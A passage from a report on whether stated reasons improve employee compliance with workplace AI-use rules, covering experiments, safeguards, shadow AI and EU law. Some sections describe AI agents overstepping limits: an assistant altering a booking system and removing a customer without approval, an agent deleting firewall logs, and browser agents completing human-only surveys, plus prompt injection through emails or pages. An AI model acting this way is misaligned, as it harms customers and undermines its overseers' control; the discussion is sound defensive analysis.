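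*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, found that training could help a little. But according to Ho and colleagues, people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This comes close to comparing an explanation with a sanction notice. Ho and colleagues think the training and the warning may both have worked mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. The follow-up also found that training could make employees overconfident, the same effect Hudson and colleagues feared from safety training.

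These results conflict with many earlier studies in which training seemed to work. Ho and colleagues note that much of the research on general security training tested university students in laboratories and measured success with quizzes and surveys. People scored higher immediately after training, but within four to five months they did no better than before it. A high quiz score is also a poor guide to what someone will do on a busy day at work. A short test at the end of an AI policy may therefore show that staff understood the reason for a rule, but not that they will follow it.

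### Harm that the rule-breaker never sees

Breaking an AI rule usually brings an immediate benefit, while any harm tends to come later and fall on someone else. According to Reason, the benefits of safety violations are also immediate, while the harms seem remote and unlikely. But some of the safety cases resemble breaking an AI rule more closely than others.

| Breach | What the person gains | Who is most likely to suffer | Would the person find out? |
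|---|---|---|---|
| Standing between moving wagons | A finished job | The shunter | Immediately |
| Clicking on a phishing link | Nothing | The employer, and people whose data it holds | Sometimes |
| Not cleaning hands | A few seconds | Patients | Rarely |
| Pasting client data into a public chatbot | Perhaps half an hour | The client | Perhaps never |

When harm is rare and hard to see, each breach seems to confirm that the rule is unnecessary. Suppose one in every 10,000 uploads of client data leads to harm that somebody notices. An employee who uploads data once every working day, or 220 times a year, has about a 98% chance of causing no noticed harm that year. But a firm with 1,000 such employees should expect about 22 incidents a year, so it has a good reason for the rule.

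A stated reason could help by telling staff about harm across the firm that they would never see themselves. It would need to describe what happened to clients rather than how many employees had uploaded data, because hearing that others break a rule tends to make people more likely to break it.

The hospital experiment is the closest match, since poor hand hygiene also mostly harms other people in ways that are hard to trace. It suggests that employers should explain what a breach could do to a client rather than to the employee. Sullivan & Cromwell's training described what had happened to other lawyers who failed to check AI output, which is closer to the sign that didn't work. Lawyers may believe as easily as doctors do that such things happen only to other people. However, a nurse sees the patient, while a client may be only a name on a file, so a reason about clients could be less persuasive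 than one about patients.

Hudson and colleagues point out that people who break a rule usually assume everyone else is following theirs. This creates another easily missed danger when the rule is to check AI output. A junior lawyer might not check the citations because a colleague will review them, while the colleague only skims them because the junior lawyer should already have checked. A good reason for the rule would therefore mention that the reviewer relies on the first check.

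The hospital's rule was also very easy to follow, because the gel was right below the sign and took a few seconds to use. Giving up a chatbot uses far more of an employee's compliance budget. Reason argues that managers should put less effort into raising penalties and more into making compliance worthwhile, with procedures that describe the quickest and most efficient way to do the job. If an approved AI tool is as good and as easy to open as the banned one, a reminder about clients may be enough to make staff choose it. Without such a tool, staff are in much the same position as the shunters, who knew why they should stay out from between the wagons but still had to couple them.

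## Has anyone tested whether explaining an AI rule helps?

As of December 2026, no known published experiment has given some employees a rule on AI use with a reason, given others the same rule without one, and recorded who broke it. The ICML trial randomly assigned a ban on AI but did not vary the explanation, and the experiments on explanations at work concern other topics, such as pay cuts and smoking bans.

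The closest tests come from researchers who run online studies. They pay participants for their own opinions or writing, so an answer from ChatGPT is often useless to them. They have tried to prevent such answers with requests, warnings, promises and technical obstacles. Most of their tests combine several of these measures, so it is hard to tell which ones worked.

### Asking online workers not to use AI

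For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues hired 720 people in July 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. The researchers randomly divided them into nine groups, which combined three versions of the instructions with three levels of difficulty in copying the abstract. One version of the instructions made no request about AI, one asked people to use their own words, and one asked them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Some people could copy the abstract as usual, some saw it as an image, and some could not copy and paste on the page. A classifier then estimated how much of the writing came from AI.

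| Instructions | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request alone lowered estimated AI use from 27.6% to 24.0%, a drop that could easily be chance with about 80 people in each group. Adding the image lowered it to 15.9%. Averaging each row gives a more reliable comparison. Estimated AI use was about 24% with no request and 19% with the direct one, a statistically significant drop of about 6 points. Each obstacle lowered AI use slightly more, by about 7 or 8 points.

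None of the nine groups received a reason for the ban. The direct request told people not to rely on AI, "as we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools", so the 6 points measure the combined effect of a rule and a warning. The indirect request came closer to giving a reason by mentioning that the researchers wanted the best human responses, but it did not prohibit AI and had no clear effect.

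The group with no request is also an imperfect comparison. Its instructions, unlike those for the other two groups, included a warning that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. Some people may have used ChatGPT because they were worried about quality.

The direct request reduced admissions of AI use much more than it reduced the classifier's estimate. Where there was no obstacle, 15.8% of people who got no request later said they had used AI, compared with 3.0% of those who got the direct request, although the researchers had promised to pay them either way. Self-reports alone would suggest that the request prevented about four-fifths of AI use, but the classifier's estimate fell by only about an eighth. Giving a reason could affect people's honesty in the same way, so a test of whether reasons help needs a measure of AI use that doesn't rely on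 self-reports.

People who got the direct request also wrote worse summaries, which included fewer of the abstract's key terms. In the version published in 2025, Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that these people became reluctant to take phrases straight from the abstract, even though the request did not forbid it. People who don't know what a rule is for may avoid more than they need to, though this experiment can't show whether an explanation would have helped.

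These results are best treated as an early baseline. The researchers expected their estimates to become outdated quickly, and chatbots that can read images have since greatly weakened one of the two obstacles.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence for explaining rules. It advises researchers to tell participants why they may not use AI, and claims that "explicit, reasoned instructions" reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Both figures come from Veselovsky and colleagues, who also counted summaries that people finished impossibly fast or that contained traces of ChatGPT's formatting. But the 7.1% is for the group that got the direct request, which included a warning about monitoring but no reason. The difference could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support Prolific's advice, though the advice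 may still be good.

### A warning about rejected work

CloudResearch, another company that recruits research participants, tried to separate the effect of a ban from that of a threat. In *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, Jaffe describes how the company gave the same survey to three groups. The first read nothing about AI, the second read a ban on using it, and the third read that the company would reject their responses if they used it. The ban reduced AI use "somewhat", and the threat reduced it most, to 1 person in 100.

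Jaffe gives no figures for the other two groups, so it is unclear how much the threat added. CloudResearch sells access to these participants, so it benefits from showing that they behave well. A fourth group that read the ban and a reason for it would have made the design very useful.

### A request with a reason and a promise

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, did give people a reason not to use AI. In the summer of 2025, they paid people on Prolific to take a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Fifty people took the ordinary version. Another 50 first saw a page explaining that the scientific integrity of the results depended on getting the real opinions of real people, in their own words. The page then asked them not to use AI tools, and they had to either agree or say they could not guarantee it.

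Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI use, such as copying text from the survey and pasting in long answers. They suspected 8% of the first group and nobody in the second, a difference of four people. If the page had no effect and those four would have used AI in either group, chance would put all four in the same group about 12% of the time. The evidence is even weaker after Xu and Malkin correct for the many other comparisons in their study, and they call the result inconclusive. They suspected only one person in a third group of 50, who took a longer survey with no request about AI.

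Repeating this test with thousands of people would make the result more certain, but it still wouldn't show how much effect the reason had. The page combined a rule, a reason and a promise, and the ordinary survey had none of them. The promise alone could have an effect, and Xu and Malkin added it because earlier research had found that people lie less in experiments after taking an oath.

The choice of participants made far more difference than the request. When Xu and Malkin ran the ordinary survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they suspected 84% of participants of using AI. They then disabled copying and pasting for another group on the site. At least 27.5% of that group may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. A reason that works on conscientious people might do little for these participants, who seem to care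 only about finishing.

### Browser agents and the same request

The request had a much clearer effect on browser agents, which are AI programs that can read web pages and fill in forms. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them, running each one 30 times on each of three versions of the survey with prompts such as "Fill out the survey for me".

| Version of the survey | Claude: surveys completed | Perplexity: surveys completed | Gemini: surveys completed |
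|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With the request for human answers | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With copying and pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Once the instructions included a request for human answers, Claude refused every time. Perplexity's agent completed seven of these surveys, but each time chose the option saying it could not guarantee it would avoid using AI. Gemini refused even the ordinary survey, because the consent form already indicated that the researchers wanted answers from people. Disabling copy and paste stopped Perplexity's agent, which pasted its text, but not Claude, which simulated typing.

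The effect of the request is too large to be chance. But the page again combined a rule, a reason and a promise, so it isn't clear which part mattered. Xu and Malkin used each agent's default settings and short prompts. They point out that users could write more detailed prompts, for example telling the agent to lie when a survey asks about AI.

The trial suggests that a rule can sometimes work through the agent, even when the employee who started the agent has never read the rule. But the agent has to come across the rule during the task, and an agent filling in a web form won't necessarily open the AI policy on the company intranet.

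### Trials without results

The largest relevant trial has no published results yet. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans on Prolific and randomly vary their pay, their bonuses, the use of tools that discourage AI, and sanctions for using AI. The trial's registration lists it as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026.

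The results, when they arrive, won't isolate the effect of giving a reason. Half of the participants will face no sanctions, and the other half will get "moral persuasion and monetary penalty" together. If AI use falls, it will be impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the persuasion. The trial is large enough to have tested persuasion and penalty separately, with about 1,000 people in every group. Moral persuasion may also differ from a stated reason, since a message can appeal to people's honesty without explaining what the rule protects.

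A smaller trial, Buschmann's *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* (2026), varied only the rule. Buschmann planned to have about 450 people write the ending of a short story, with instructions that allowed AI, banned it, or didn't mention it. The registration gives no results either. They would help show what a rule achieves without a reason, but not whether adding one helps, because no group got a reason.

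Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, recommend reminding participants what the researchers expect and asking them to affirm that their answers are authentic. They also warn that drawing too much attention to AI can make participants suspicious. Combining measures makes sense for researchers who only want clean data, since they have little reason to find out which one worked. But an employer deciding whether to explain its rules needs to know whether the explanation itself made a difference.

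### Evidence from inside organisations

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied only how its use was structured. They wanted to know how to get more out of the tool, not whether staff would obey a rule, but a similar experiment could vary the wording of a policy.

*Toward Artificial Intelligence Compliance*, by Wei, Zhang and Dong, comes closest to measuring obedience to AI policies at work. The study followed 303 employees over time, using surveys, personnel records and system logs. Employees who received positive feedback on their performance complied more with the company's AI policies, and those who received negative feedback complied less. Both effects were stronger among employees with a stronger "AI identity", meaning roughly that they saw AI as part of who they were at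 work. A separate randomised experiment supported the effects of feedback.

*Toward Artificial Intelligence Compliance* shows that researchers can study compliance with AI policies without relying only on self-reports, and that a manager's behaviour can affect compliance even when the rule stays the same. It doesn't show whether explaining a policy affects compliance, because the researchers varied the feedback, not the explanation.

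A different study, *Chat First, Worry Later*, found that people whose employers had a policy on generative AI used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, but that the type of policy made little difference. The researchers conclude that having a policy matters more than its content.

That conclusion is based on how often people used ChatGPT and for how many purposes, not on whether they followed the rules. Someone who pasted in client data every day would count as a frequent user. The study also provides almost no information about explanations. Only 12 of the 103 people with a policy reported that they needed training before they could use the tool, and the researchers grouped this requirement with limits on which departments had access. The data are also old, from around the start of 2024, and employers that write policies may differ from other employers in many ways.

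The study's participants judged only 36% of statements about how ChatGPT handles data correctly, and 90% wrongly believed its privacy policy guaranteed that personal information would be anonymous. People with a workplace policy did better, but still got fewer than 40% right. Many employees evidently don't know the facts that an explanation would give them. However, in organisations without a policy, people who knew more about how ChatGPT handles data used it more often. Explaining the risks may therefore not make people use AI less, although it could make them more careful about what they enter.

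Research on students has similar gaps. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) found that students at an American college said they would use AI less under stricter policies. The finding measures intentions, and many of the students lacked information about the rules. In interviews for *Wording Matters*, students linked their compliance to the consequences they expected. One recalled a course that banned generative AI but had no apparent way to enforce the ban.

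Two registered trials vary the explanation of an instruction, but neither concerns a rule about using AI. *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* is a plan for an experiment on a large shrimp farm, where managers tell workers when to harvest each pond. All the workers will see an AI tool's harvest recommendations, and some will also be able to ask a chatbot for the reasons behind them. The researchers will check whether the workers harvest as their manager instructed. *Employee Reactions to Company Policy Change* varies how managers justify a change in a company's sustainability policy, and measures whether people then claim more hours than they worked. A test of AI rules could likewise measure what people do rather than how they feel about the explanation.

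### A test that would isolate the reason

An employer with a few thousand staff could run the missing experiment by displaying its rule against pasting client data into public chatbots whenever someone opens one on a company laptop. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would see only the rule. The other half would also see a sentence about what could happen to the client.

Both messages would link to the same approved tool and include the same monitoring notice. The bare version could add a neutral sentence, such as the date of the policy's last update, to make the two messages equally long. Otherwise, the explained rule might work better just because people spent more time reading it.

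The employer would also have to make sure that staff read the rule, since few people in Verì's study said they knew their company's AI policy. Staff could answer a short question about what the rule prohibits before they continue to the chatbot. The question would have to be the same in both groups and leave out the reason. However, a message on the screen would also remind staff of the rule, so the result might not apply to a document that they read once a year.

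The main outcome would be the share of people who try to send client data to a public chatbot at least once in three months, according to the company's network records. The monitoring software could record and block each attempt so that no client data leaks. Being blocked might change what someone does next, but it can't affect their first attempt, which is all this outcome counts.

Network records would miss anyone who switched to their own phone. A survey at the end could cover this, but the answers might be unreliable, since the request in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment seems to have made people less willing to admit to using AI. However, if breaches fell and use of the approved tool rose by a similar amount, most people had probably switched to it instead of hiding what they did.

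### How many people the test needs

Suppose 10% of staff would break the bare rule within three months, and giving the reason would halve this to 5%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share who break the bare rule and p₂ is the share who break the explained one. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, which gives about 430 people per group.

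The 10% is a plausible guess. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were told not to consult outside sources and were reminded if they left the page. About 13% of those given no AI assistant still showed signs of having used AI. Netskope's network records suggest a lower rate for data violations, at 3% of AI users a month. The number of people needed depends heavily on the rate and on how much giving a reason reduces it.

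| Share who break the bare rule | Share who break the explained rule | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| 3% | 1.5% | About 1,500 |

The third row shows why it matters whether staff read the message. If a reason halved breaches among people who read it, but only half of staff did, the overall rate would fall from 10% to 7.5% rather than 5%. The employer would then need more than four times as many people to detect the effect.

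The existing experiments are far too small to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 5%. With 50 people per group, as in Xu and Malkin's study, a test would detect it only about one time in six. Buschmann estimates that a test with 150 people per group can detect differences of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, so it would probably miss a 5-point fall too.

Assigning whole teams rather than individuals increases the required sample again. People in the same team tend to behave alike, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. Researchers therefore multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ measures how similar team members are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Assigning whole teams is still worth doing because colleagues talk, and the reason could otherwise reach people who are supposed to see only the bare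 rule.

For teams of ten with a ρ of 0.05, the employer would need about 625 people in each group, or 63 teams, instead of 430 people. If colleagues copy each other's use of chatbots, ρ could be much higher. At a ρ of 0.2, each group would need about 1,200 people.

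## What should safeguards assume about the people who use AI?

Employers have to decide how to protect client data before anyone has run the missing experiment. They have many safeguards to choose from, and a written rule is only the cheapest. Most of the evidence suggests planning for well-meaning but busy employees who last read the AI policy months ago and have a chatbot on their phones. Some others will knowingly break the rule.

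### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | What it needs from the user | A typical way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | To read it, remember it, see that it applies and choose to obey | An employee with a deadline pastes in a client's accounts |
| Training | To pay attention, and to remember it months later | People click through the course |
| Approved tool | To prefer it to the chatbot they already use | It can't open the file they are working on |
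| Reminder at the moment of use | To read it before dismissing it | People stop noticing it after a few weeks |
| Block or data filter | Not to look for a way round it | Someone does the same task on their own phone |
| Limits on what an AI agent can reach | Not to give the agent more access than it needs | Someone grants broad access to save time, and nobody withdraws it |
| Logging | To work on systems the employer can see | Nobody reads the log until after a leak |
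| Independent check of output | To send the work to the checker | The checker assumes that the author has already checked |

Written rules, training, approved tools and reminders all depend on the employee's cooperation. The main advantage of blocks and limits on agents is that they also work on people who have never read the policy. Logging alone prevents nothing, but it can show an employer which tools staff want. An independent check can catch an invented court case, but it can't retrieve a client's accounts after someone has sent them outside the company.

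Employers can give the reason for a rule in the training and the reminder as well as the policy, and doing so may also make a block work better. An employee who sees an unexplained error page may take it for a technical fault and switch to their phone. An employee who reads on that page that clients have not agreed to share their data at least knows that using the phone poses the same problem.

Reminders have had mixed results in other fields. Signs that mentioned patients raised hand hygiene in one hospital but made almost no difference in a much larger trial. The most useful figures on approved tools come from a vendor, Netskope. In its records, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell as company-managed accounts spread, but there was no comparison group of companies that didn't provide accounts. There is also some evidence for technical obstacles. In the experiment with online workers,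 people used AI a little less when the text was harder to copy.

### What infrastructure operators have tried

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water. People at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common, and one person estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it. Governments call such services critical infrastructure because a failure could endanger public safety or the economy, and they regulate them closely. If strict organisations could eliminate shadow AI, these should be among the first to do so.

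The remaining organisation had observed no shadow AI, and credited its early decision to block every unapproved tool. That may be right, but it would also have observed none on its network if its staff had all switched to using AI on their own phones.

Many of the organisations had supplied an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and some blocked public chatbots only after doing so. One manager thought that staff without tools would "find a way to get the tools". Managers said that supplying them reduced unapproved use but did not end it. At one organisation, people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and carried on. In Microsoft's survey, too, many people who used unapproved tools did so out of habit. An employer that takes a year to approve a tool therefore has to overcome the habits staff have formed in the meantime, as well as offer something good enough.

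Approved tools can also create problems, even when employees follow a rule to use only those tools. Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers switch on new AI features in software the organisation already uses, sometimes mentioning them only in the small print. One manager worried that an employee could use an AI tool to work out what a colleague earns by combining documents the employee was allowed to open.

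Training was popular at nearly all of the organisations, and managers often considered it more effective than technical restrictions. The large phishing trials give reason to doubt that, since training barely reduced the share of people who clicked. The organisations' courses covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned shadow AI, so an employee could complete one without learning whether the rules applied to ChatGPT on a personal phone. One organisation also shows an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive data, and another uses software that nudges people towards compliant behaviour. The study collected managers' opinions of such measures but did not test their effects.

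Some managers judged how serious a leak was by whether it involved customers. One dismissed an incident because it involved no customer data and so "nothing that would be compliance related". But staff at these organisations had uploaded engineering drawings and draft documents for regulators. A drawing of a water treatment plant could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a customer's address. A policy that bans public chatbots "to protect our customers' privacy" would encourage the same mistake, because an employee could reasonably conclude that the drawing was safe to upload. An infrastructure operator needs to give a reason that covers its equipment as well as its customers.

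The managers reported no serious harm from shadow AI, and several gave this as a reason to tolerate it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that each harmless breach makes the next one seem more normal. Senior managers may also under-report harm, because they can't see what happens on personal devices and have some incentive to describe leaks at their own organisation as minor.

### A worked example

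The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, each tempted to paste client data into a public chatbot 20 times a month, or 20,000 times in total. If 5% of these temptations end in a breach under a rule given without a reason, the firm has 1,000 breaches a month. Suppose also that explaining the rule prevents a quarter of these breaches, and that a block stops 80% of the rest.

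| Safeguard | Breaches if nobody gets round the block | Breaches if 30% of blocked attempts move to personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rule only | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stated reason | 750 | 750 |
| Block | 200 | 440 |
| Stated reason and block | 150 | 330 |

In the last column, the block alone stops 800 attempts, but 240 of those employees try again on their own devices, which brings the total from 200 to 440. With the stated reason as well, the block stops 600 attempts and 180 move, which brings the total from 150 to 330. The general formula is

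breaches = 1,000 × (1 − r) × [1 − b(1 − d)]

where r is the share of breaches that the reason prevents, b is the share of the remaining attempts that the block stops, and d is the share of blocked attempts that move to personal devices.

At these values, the block prevents far more breaches than the reason, even when some people get round it. The two would be equally effective only if d, the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, reached about 69%. But adding the reason to the block becomes more valuable as d rises, because an employee who accepts the reason has no wish to try again on their phone. It prevents another 50 breaches a month if no blocked attempts move elsewhere, and another 110 if 30% do.

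The firm's own records could also be misleading. After the block, logged breaches would fall from 1,000 to 200, a drop of 80%, but the log would not include the 240 breaches on personal devices. With those included, the drop would be 56%.

These results depend on the example's assumptions. The least certain is that giving a reason prevents a quarter of breaches, which is only a guess. The example also assumes that the reason is equally persuasive to people whose uploads the block would catch and those whose uploads it would miss. If it persuaded only people whose uploads the block would have caught anyway, the two safeguards together would leave 200 breaches instead of 150, even if nobody used a personal device. If it persuaded everyone whose uploads the block would miss, there would be no breaches left.

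The example also assumes that giving a reason doesn't change what people do once the block stops them. If a reason halved the share who move to personal devices, from 30% to 15%, the two safeguards together would leave 240 breaches rather than 330. The example counts every breach as equally harmful, but a breach on a personal account is probably worse, because the firm won't know that it needs to warn the client.

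Blocks also sometimes stop harmless work, which the table leaves out. If the same employees sent 100,000 harmless prompts a month and the filter wrongly stopped 1% of them, it would interrupt harmless work 1,000 times a month, more often than it stopped a breach. Employees who are repeatedly blocked for no good reason have more cause to look for a way round the filter.

An approved tool would instead reduce how often people are tempted. If it halved those occasions and nothing else changed, every number in the table would halve. The reason and the block together would then leave 165 breaches a month, even if 30% of blocked attempts moved to personal devices.

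### The case against heavy monitoring

An employer could try to close the remaining gaps by recording everything that staff type, but monitoring at that scale takes a lot of staff time. At one of the Australian infrastructure operators, data-leak monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 217 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in a month.

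Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. Software that inspects prompts will read whatever people type, including questions about an illness or a difficult manager. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect less. It looks for signs of AI agents on a laptop, but never reads the content of anyone's work or blocks anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge. However, a system that never reads content can't detect whether client data went into the tool. An employer that wants to know this has to accept some intrusion, though it could inspect only uploads from client folders.

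Heavy monitoring may also make staff trust their employer less. An employee who expects a warning for trying a new chatbot has little reason to ask whether it is safe. Some of the infrastructure managers avoided strict controls partly for this reason. The evidence is less clear than they assume. In Tyler and Blader's national survey, employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour reported following the rules more. People may accept a manager noticing what they do much more readily than software that reads every prompt, but the survey didn't compare the two.

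A ban can also cause displacement, where people move the forbidden activity somewhere the employer can't see. One manager argued that after a ban, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". Many of the organisations preferred to watch which public tools staff used, then talk to staff about approved alternatives. The argument is sensible, but it comes from managers who had mostly decided against strict blocking, and the study didn't measure how many people would have switched to their phones.

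Some monitoring can still be useful. Verizon found that data violations tend to be concentrated in a small group of people. If so, an employer could do a lot of good by finding the few employees who upload client files every week and asking what they need. It might be able to find them by counting uploads to public chatbots, without reading anyone's prompts.

### Checks that don't rely on the author

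A weakness of rules that tell people to check AI output is that the person checking is usually the one who used AI to save time. When asked about review, one infrastructure manager said, "they should". The lawyers who filed invented citations also had a duty to check them.

Having somebody else check a report can catch errors that a careless author misses, but it still relies on the author's honesty if the firm only checks reports that disclose AI use. Suppose staff use AI for 100 reports and disclose it for 30. If errors are equally common across all 100, a checker who finds 90% of the errors in the disclosed reports will catch only 27% of the total. Since people can lose credit by disclosing AI use, a firm would do better to check a sample of all reports, or every report where a mistake would be serious, whether or not the author mentions AI.

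The checker also needs a definite task. AI tools invent plausible cases, so someone who reads a legal brief to see whether it makes sense may not notice an invented one, but looking up every cited case in a court database will reveal it. Software can confirm that each case exists, which leaves a person to decide whether it supports the argument.

### AI agents and unapproved access

Most AI use rules tell people what they may do with a tool, but an AI agent may do something its user never asked for. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that changed a booking system to reserve gym classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Its user had not explicitly approved that step, so giving the user a rule against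 it, however well explained, would probably not have helped.

Limits on what an agent can access don't depend on anyone anticipating such behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

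In one of the guide's scenarios, a company gives an agent permission to change files on all its computers so that it can install security updates. Someone inside the company then asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", which are records that could reveal an attack. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. Restricting the agent to installing updates would have prevented this, but a written policy against deleting logs would not have.

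These limits need ongoing review. In another scenario from the guide, a company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to make work easier, and reviews the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to approve payments. The advice is also hard to follow in full, because answering clients' emails is one of the more obvious uses for an agent and necessarily involves sensitive information.

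Agents that the employer doesn't know about are even harder to guard against, because it can't limit their access or check their permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain all the data and privileges the agent had. An employee who installs an agent may think of it as a better chatbot, without realising that it can act with their own access rights. Explaining the reason for a rule could tell such employees something they don't know.

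It is unclear how common unapproved agents are. None of the infrastructure managers had seen any, and several said shadow AI at their organisation was just chat. But the interviews ended in April 2026, and agents are harder to spot on a network than chatbots. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that companies' security teams see only about a third of the AI in use. The vendor benefits if companies believe this, but managers who can't see agents can't reliably report that there are none.

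Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make unapproved technology spread faster. An agent can write scripts and set up automatic tasks that nobody has approved, and some of these may create more. In their model, the total grows exponentially if new tools appear faster than the organisation removes old ones. Suppose a company starts with 100 unapproved tools, and each month the existing ones give rise to 10% more while the IT department removes 5%. The company would have about 180 after a year. If the department removed 15%, it would have about 54. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis stress that their model doesn't measure anything. But it does show why an employer might want to find unapproved agents early, and staff are more likely to mention them if they don't expect to be punished.

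### Writing the rule into the tool

An employer can also put its rule in the AI tool's instructions. Many business versions of chatbots let a company write standing instructions, which the AI model receives along with each employee's messages. A law firm could instruct its chatbot to mark every citation as unchecked and to explain that AI tools sometimes invent cases. The lawyer would then see the rule and the reason on the document when they mattered, without having to remember any training.

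This works only in tools that the employer controls, not in a public chatbot on an employee's phone. It also comes too late for some data rules, because a confidential file has already reached the company that runs the assistant by the time the assistant can respond. It is better suited to rules about output and actions, such as a rule that an agent must ask for approval before it sends an email.

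An instruction to an AI model is not a technical control either. The six agencies warn that agents may "bypass system-level instructions" to achieve their objectives, and that attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. One of the browser agents that encountered a survey's request for human answers sometimes continued anyway. If an agent must never delete a file, it is safer to remove its permission to delete files than to tell it not to.

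Including the reason for a rule in a model's instructions could help the model handle cases the rule doesn't mention, as it could help a person. It could also help users argue that the rule doesn't apply. If the reason given is that clients have not agreed to share their data, a user can claim that this client has, and the tool may have no way to verify that.

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a constitution that it uses to train its models. The document mostly gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. One developer's decision about how to train a model isn't evidence that employees follow rules better when they know the reason. The evidence about people doesn't carry over to models either, because nurses and peer reviewers have habits, deadlines and reputations, while a model's response to an instruction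 depends on how its developer trained it.

The effect of giving a reason is much easier to test on a model than on staff. A company could run the same few hundred requests through its assistant twice, once with only the rule in the instructions and once with the reason added, and count the failures each time. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which could be often. One infrastructure manager complained that suppliers do this "whenever they want".

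### What authorities ask of employers

In September 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to aim to reduce shadow AI, not eliminate it. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said in comments reported by Infosecurity Magazine that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended clear limits on what counts as secure use, and open discussion of the tools staff would like. The passages ITPro quotes from the advice are milder than its description of a call for a crackdown. In them, the NCSC encourages employers to raise awareness of the risks and understand what employees need, and predicts that staff will keep adopting new AI services wherever security policies can't meet the needs of the business.

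The agency has held this view for some time. Simon B (2023) wrote in *Spotlight on shadow IT*, an NCSC blog post, that technical controls are "only part of the solution" and that organisations should find out why people go around them. The advice fits the evidence on unmet needs, but it is expert judgement, and an employer can't use it to predict how much any one safeguard will achieve.

The European Union goes further and imposes legal duties. The most relevant parts of its AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, are Articles 4 and 26. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and covers deployers in general. Article 26 covers only deployers of systems the law classes as high-risk. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed Article 4 and postponed Article 26. They took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital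 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

| Duty | What a deployer must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff | Since 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 26, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | Follow the system's instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs and inform workers | From 2 December 2027 |
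| Article 26, for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 4, which used to require employers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Employers now only have to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies in particular. An employer could probably meet the new duty with a reasonable training course, but its staff might still not follow the AI policy, just as the hospital employees who had recently completed security training still clicked on phishing emails.

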